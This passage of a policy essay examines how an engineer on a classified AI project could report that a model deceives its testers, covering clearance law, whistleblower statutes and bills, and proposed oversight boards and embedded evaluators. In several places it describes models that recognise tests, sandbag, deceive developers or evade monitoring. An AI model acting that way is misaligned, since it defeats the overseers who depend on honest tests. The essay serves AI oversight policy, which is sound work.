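The engineer's employer can't easily fire her for a protected report, but the government might take away her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, partly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. It held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that such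 decisions belong to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

The ruling has a sensible basis, because judging whether someone will keep secrets is partly guesswork and an agency might have to reveal intelligence in court to defend its decision. But it weakens the protection for defense contractors' employees when a clearance is at stake. A jury could find that the lab had punished the engineer for her report, but it could not restore her clearance, and without one she could not return to the project.

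Since 2014 a statute has forbidden officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. The employee has to appeal within the executive branch, where a panel of inspectors general can recommend a remedy. An agency's own employee, such as an NSA tester, loses both this protection and that of the intelligence law's ban on reprisals if the agency's head dismisses them under certain national security powers and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

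Fear of losing a clearance does the most damage when few people know about a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three cleared employees have seen it. If each has a 60% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94.

If fear reduces each person's chance to 20%, the result is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

If 30 people witness a fault, at least one will almost certainly report it, even if each has only a 20% chance of doing so. A compartmented program may have only three witnesses, so it needs better protection for each of them than an ordinary company does.

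### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, used the official channels and was later prosecuted. After the September 11 attacks, he told his superiors, congressional investigators and the Defense Department's inspector general about problems at the agency. He thought the NSA was wasting money on a surveillance system called Trailblazer when a cheaper one, ThinThread, worked better and did more to protect Americans' privacy.

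The official channels partly worked. The inspector general began an audit after several of Drake's allies filed a complaint in 2002, and Drake gave the auditors evidence. Their December 2004 report supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, but the report was classified, and the NSA did not abandon the system until 2006.

Drake then gave a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information that he said was unclassified. FBI agents investigating a different leak searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, including illegally keeping national defense documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In 2011 prosecutors dropped those charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, a misdemeanor. The judge criticized how long the government had kept Drake waiting and sentenced him to probation and community service.

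Drake had also talked to a reporter, so his use of official channels does not by itself explain why the government prosecuted him. But his lawyers argued that some of the papers at his home were connected with his help for the inspector general. The engineer could face a similar problem if she copied her test logs in case someone deleted them. The law that lets her give secrets to an inspector general does not excuse her from the rules on removing and storing classified material. She would have to leave the logs where they are and rely on investigators to get them before anyone deletes them.

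### Writing after leaving the project

The engineer would still have a duty to protect secrets if she left the lab to speak more freely. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement to submit certain writing to the government for prepublication review, even after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book that he had not submitted, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

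Prepublication reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information. But someone who leaves a classified AI project may want to write about deceptive models in general, and a reviewer may find it hard to tell what she learned on the project from what she already knew. Even if the reviewer approves every word, the delay could do harm. She might also decide not to write at all.

### Proposed and existing laws for AI employees

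Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The reference to national security would help the engineer, because a deceptive military model might endanger an operation without threatening the public.

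Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees could take misalignment warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a letter of support from 22 groups. Grassley argues that AI companies' nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage employees from reporting problems to the government.

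The bill would do more about commercial secrecy than about classification. Nothing in its published summaries suggests that it would restore a lost clearance or let more people see classified evidence. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the bill still in committee in July 2026, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

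California already has a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects frontier lab employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people at the company. The largest labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

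SB 53 is unusual because it mentions deceptive models. A lab must tell the state if a model deceives the lab to escape its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it, and a lab could argue that the engineer's disguised tests were of that kind.

The state law probably does little to help her report problems in classified work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and a state cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. The law could still help if she found the same fault in the lab's commercial model, since she could report that finding without mentioning the secret project.

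### Leaks

If every lawful route fails, she could give the story to a journalist, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*. Leaks can work when official channels have not. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize this, and Congress voted to end it within weeks.

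People who leak classified information face severe personal consequences. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, leaked a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Courts have not let defendants in such cases argue that the public benefited from what they revealed.

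The security objection to leaking is also serious. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. A leaker decides alone which details are safe to reveal, and may be wrong. The engineer's logs could help an attacker if she published them, but without them officials could more easily deny her story.

A leak could also make later warnings less likely, because a project that has had one will probably give fewer people access to its test results. Officials who want to prevent leaks have their own reason to make the lawful routes work. Drake, for example, contacted the newspaper only after he had tried his superiors, Congress and the inspector general and believed that nothing had changed.

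## The case that the outcome depends on how the project is designed

Several proposals would have a project decide in advance what it can safely reveal, so that nobody has to leak a warning. The project could keep secret a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy) and instructions for exploiting the model's faults. It could still give outsiders a dependable way to learn that testers had found a danger. If this is right, secrecy alone doesn't lead to the outcome Kokotajlo fears or the one Aschenbrenner hopes for, and much depends on which reporting routes exist before the first serious warning.

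### Reporting inside a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. Her recommendations for reducing the dangers draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but no AI project has tried them.

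She lists only three of the four priorities she announces: continuing to assess how hard it is to align such systems, keeping the option of abandoning a race, and planning for what happens after AGI exists. The option to stop matters most for warnings, because leaders who have ruled out stopping have little reason to consider evidence that they should stop.

Four of her seven safety features deal directly with warnings: rules for escalating information, protocols for pausing, a board with binding authority, and separate teams for audit and risk estimates. The other three are a body that tracks foreign rivals, a project to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI systems may automate the research.

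Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, after each specified increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance. Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, and the audit and risk teams, so no single recipient could suppress one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting to be well below the threshold for stopping. If the list included deception, the imagined engineer's team would have to report her finding even if her team lead doubted it.

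For emergencies, she suggests adapting CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. In her version, contractors could write messages and the NSA might run the system. According to a 1979 description of CRITIC, only the NSA could send a message on to its final recipients. If a project copied this rule, one agency could block its fastest route for warnings.

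Less urgent disagreements would go to a panel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors. There, three reviewers, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical dissent and try to resolve it. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. Anonymity wouldn't help the engineer much, since everyone on the project would know she was the one who had disguised her tests.

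### Making the project prove its case

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocols, even junior technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague who would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota gives factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse the rule, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team quickly decides.

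The board would vote before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it more access. The technical teams would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. This would put the burden of persuasion on the people who want to continue, whereas in an ordinary company it falls on the engineer who wants to stop.

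Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that a board has five members and that each independently has a 40% chance of being convinced by a true warning. If it takes three votes to stop, the chance of a halt is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

If it takes four votes to continue, two doubters are enough to stop the project, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.66.

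The stricter rule also causes more false alarms. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly doubting a safe model, the share of safe models that the board halts rises from about 1% to 8%. If all five members rely on the same briefing and reach the same view, the voting rule makes no difference.

Separate teams are meant to keep bias out of the briefings. One team would only estimate risks, because people who also weigh the benefits of continuing may skew their estimates. The body that tracks China would be separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify moving faster. For audits, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise.

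Her design does much less for people outside the executive branch. Congress would give the board its powers, but the reporting lines she describes stay within the project and the executive branch. The public would depend mostly on existing law. If the project were a defense contract, for example, the Defense Department would have to publish its inspector general's twice-yearly findings, except material that could threaten national security.

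### What Kokotajlo would open

Under Kokotajlo's compromise, the public would know what the newest systems can do and could criticize the people making the hard decisions. Scientists outside the project could do alignment research on the models and challenge the safety case, but nobody outside would get the weights.

The AI Futures Project essay suggests some concrete commitments. Once a system reached a certain benchmark score, the company would publish its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case, keep it up to date and let employees criticize it online without prior approval.

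The engineer could then say publicly that the safety case relied on tests the model could recognize. Many of the 10,000 researchers could run their own disguised tests, so they might find the fault even if she had never noticed it. Kokotajlo expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into studying the models and the safety case. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would join the discussion. He is less confident in these policies than in his account of the danger.

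The compromise fits commercial models better than military ones. A model trained on secret documents might repeat parts of them to a researcher, so a defense agency could hardly open it to 10,000 people. Researchers could study the commercial model it came from, but they would miss any fault the military version acquired later.

### Research centers as a second opinion

A narrower proposal would keep the June 2026 testing order and add an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The Defense Department would designate federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Cleared officials would still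 make the final decision.

These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts, so they could probably start quickly. They don't depend on money from the labs they would assess, because the terms of their government sponsorship restrict outside work. However, their main customer is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a center might hesitate to tell the department that the NSA director had made a mistake.

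A second team of assessors would make review less narrow, at least for hacking ability. They might also notice that a model was deliberately failing tasks. But the benchmark doesn't have to include tests for deception, so the agencies would need to add some before anyone could count on a second opinion about the engineer's finding. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to covered models. The public would then know how the government chooses partners, but not what the tests found.

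### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic without waiting for a law to require it, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

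An engineer at Anthropic could therefore show her logs to an outside expert soon after finding a fault, and METR could publish the conclusion even if her managers disagreed. It is too early to tell how well this works. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without this access.

OpenAI signed more limited agreements on 16 November with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them, a question close to the engineer's problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because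 a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it may not publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

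The blogger welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and no evaluator will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, and the blogger finds this plausible.

Formal access for outside evaluators is also of little use if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in the fall for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if the company is right, its remaining employees may hesitate to show an evaluator something embarrassing.

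These arrangements address commercial secrecy. On a classified project, the evaluators would also have to hold clearances and have a need to know. METR can't learn from Anthropic how the military uses Claude Gov, because Anthropic can't see that either.

### A bill that would require reports

The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into legal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that developers would also have to publish reports on their models. OpenAI supports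 the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

Under the approach that the nonprofit Fathom (2026) promotes, the government would license competing organizations to do the audits and could revoke a license if an organization's work proved unreliable. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The public could learn of the engineer's finding from a published model report if the same fault appeared in a commercial model. Neither a lab nor an auditor could lawfully publish classified results. For those, Congress could require a full classified report to its own committees and an unclassified summary for everyone else, but the bill's publicized provisions do not include this.

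The bill might also weaken an existing safeguard. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's requirement to report certain deceptive models could then disappear unless the federal definition of an incident covered them. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

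### A board for nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, is a working example of independent oversight. It monitors safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

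The department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it does not have to accept them. The board publishes those recommendations without classified information, so the public can see what the board recommended and how the energy secretary answered. It also publishes regular reports from staff stationed at major sites. If a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the board must also send it to the president.

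A similar board for AI could publicly recommend that an agency stop relying on a model's ordinary safety tests. A secret annex could list the clues that the model uses to recognize a test. The engineer's conclusion would then reach Congress and the public in the experts' own words, and the agency would still have to explain any refusal to act.

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted which facilities and documents the board could see. The board objected that the order conflicted with its founding law. Congress sided with the board and strengthened its right of access in December 2019, about 19 months after the order, which is longer than an AI model usually remains among the most capable.

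Nuclear safety also has more settled standards than AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A president could therefore appoint distinguished AI researchers who knew little about deceptive models. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI board to have stronger powers than the nuclear board, including a legal right to block the training and internal use of models.

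### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main audience | Who appoints the reviewers | What they may publish | Failure it would mainly repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Project leaders and the president | The president, with Senate approval | Not specified | Loss and delay |
| Kokotajlo's compromise | Scientists and the public | Not specified; the company would grant access | Criticism of the models and the safety case | Narrowed review |
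| Federally funded research centers | The NSA and other agencies | The Defense Department | Not specified; test results would probably stay secret | Narrowed review |
| METR's team at Anthropic | The lab and the public | Anthropic | Findings, subject to narrow redactions | Distortion and narrowed review |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | The lab and, for some findings, the public | OpenAI | Varies; Transluce may not report publicly on internal-only models | Narrowed review |
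| FRONTIER Act | The government and the public | Government licenses the auditors | Labs would publish reports on their models | Loss |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (existing) | The energy secretary and the public | The president, with Senate approval | Recommendations, without classified information | Distortion and narrowed review |

None of the new proposals is meant mainly to inform Congress. Legislators could read whatever became public, but they would learn about a classified fault only if another law required someone to tell them or an official chose to. Congress once required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it informed, and a similar duty would fill this gap better than anything in the table.

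### Leaks and friendly reviewers

More reviewers mean more people who could leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers has a one in 10,000 chance per year of passing something harmful to a rival. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

For 20 equally careful cleared reviewers, it would be only 0.2%. But the 10,000 could reveal only what they had learned by using the model, while the 20 might know exactly how to exploit its faults. This is another reason to share conclusions more widely than technical details.

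Attackers can also target outside reviewers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work for other companies. This seems reasonable because a reviewer can usually tell that a model is hiding its mistakes without knowing every detail of how it works.

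Reviewers who keep their access for years may come to share the project's outlook, as members of the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Financial ties can have the same effect. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a business group together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators so that they would not depend on the labs.

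Cleared reviewers face an additional pressure because the government can revoke the clearance their work requires. Fixed terms and a right to publish their disagreements would help, as would rotating some of them out before they become too comfortable.

### Delay, and a president who disagrees

Reviews take time. The federation admits that its research centers would add a step and some cost, but considers both manageable. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety cases would cause much longer delays. She doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing one for a system far more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Officials who believed China was close behind might respond by lowering the standard. Designers who expect this could set shorter deadlines for minor decisions and require the supermajority only for steps that are hard to reverse.

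It is harder to design a project that can withstand a hostile president. The White House has silenced CAISI, and some officials linked the removal of its new director to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Even a commission with legal powers offers limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five NRC commissioners, and Hanson said he was given no cause. A president can also leave seats empty until a board can no longer make decisions.

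Congress could slow down a president who wants to remove a reviewer by requiring him to explain the removal to its committees and letting the remaining staff send those committees any unfinished findings. But he would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. The people with the most to lose from independent review would also have a large say in how the project is designed, so reformers have a better chance of getting these rules adopted before there is an embarrassing warning to suppress.
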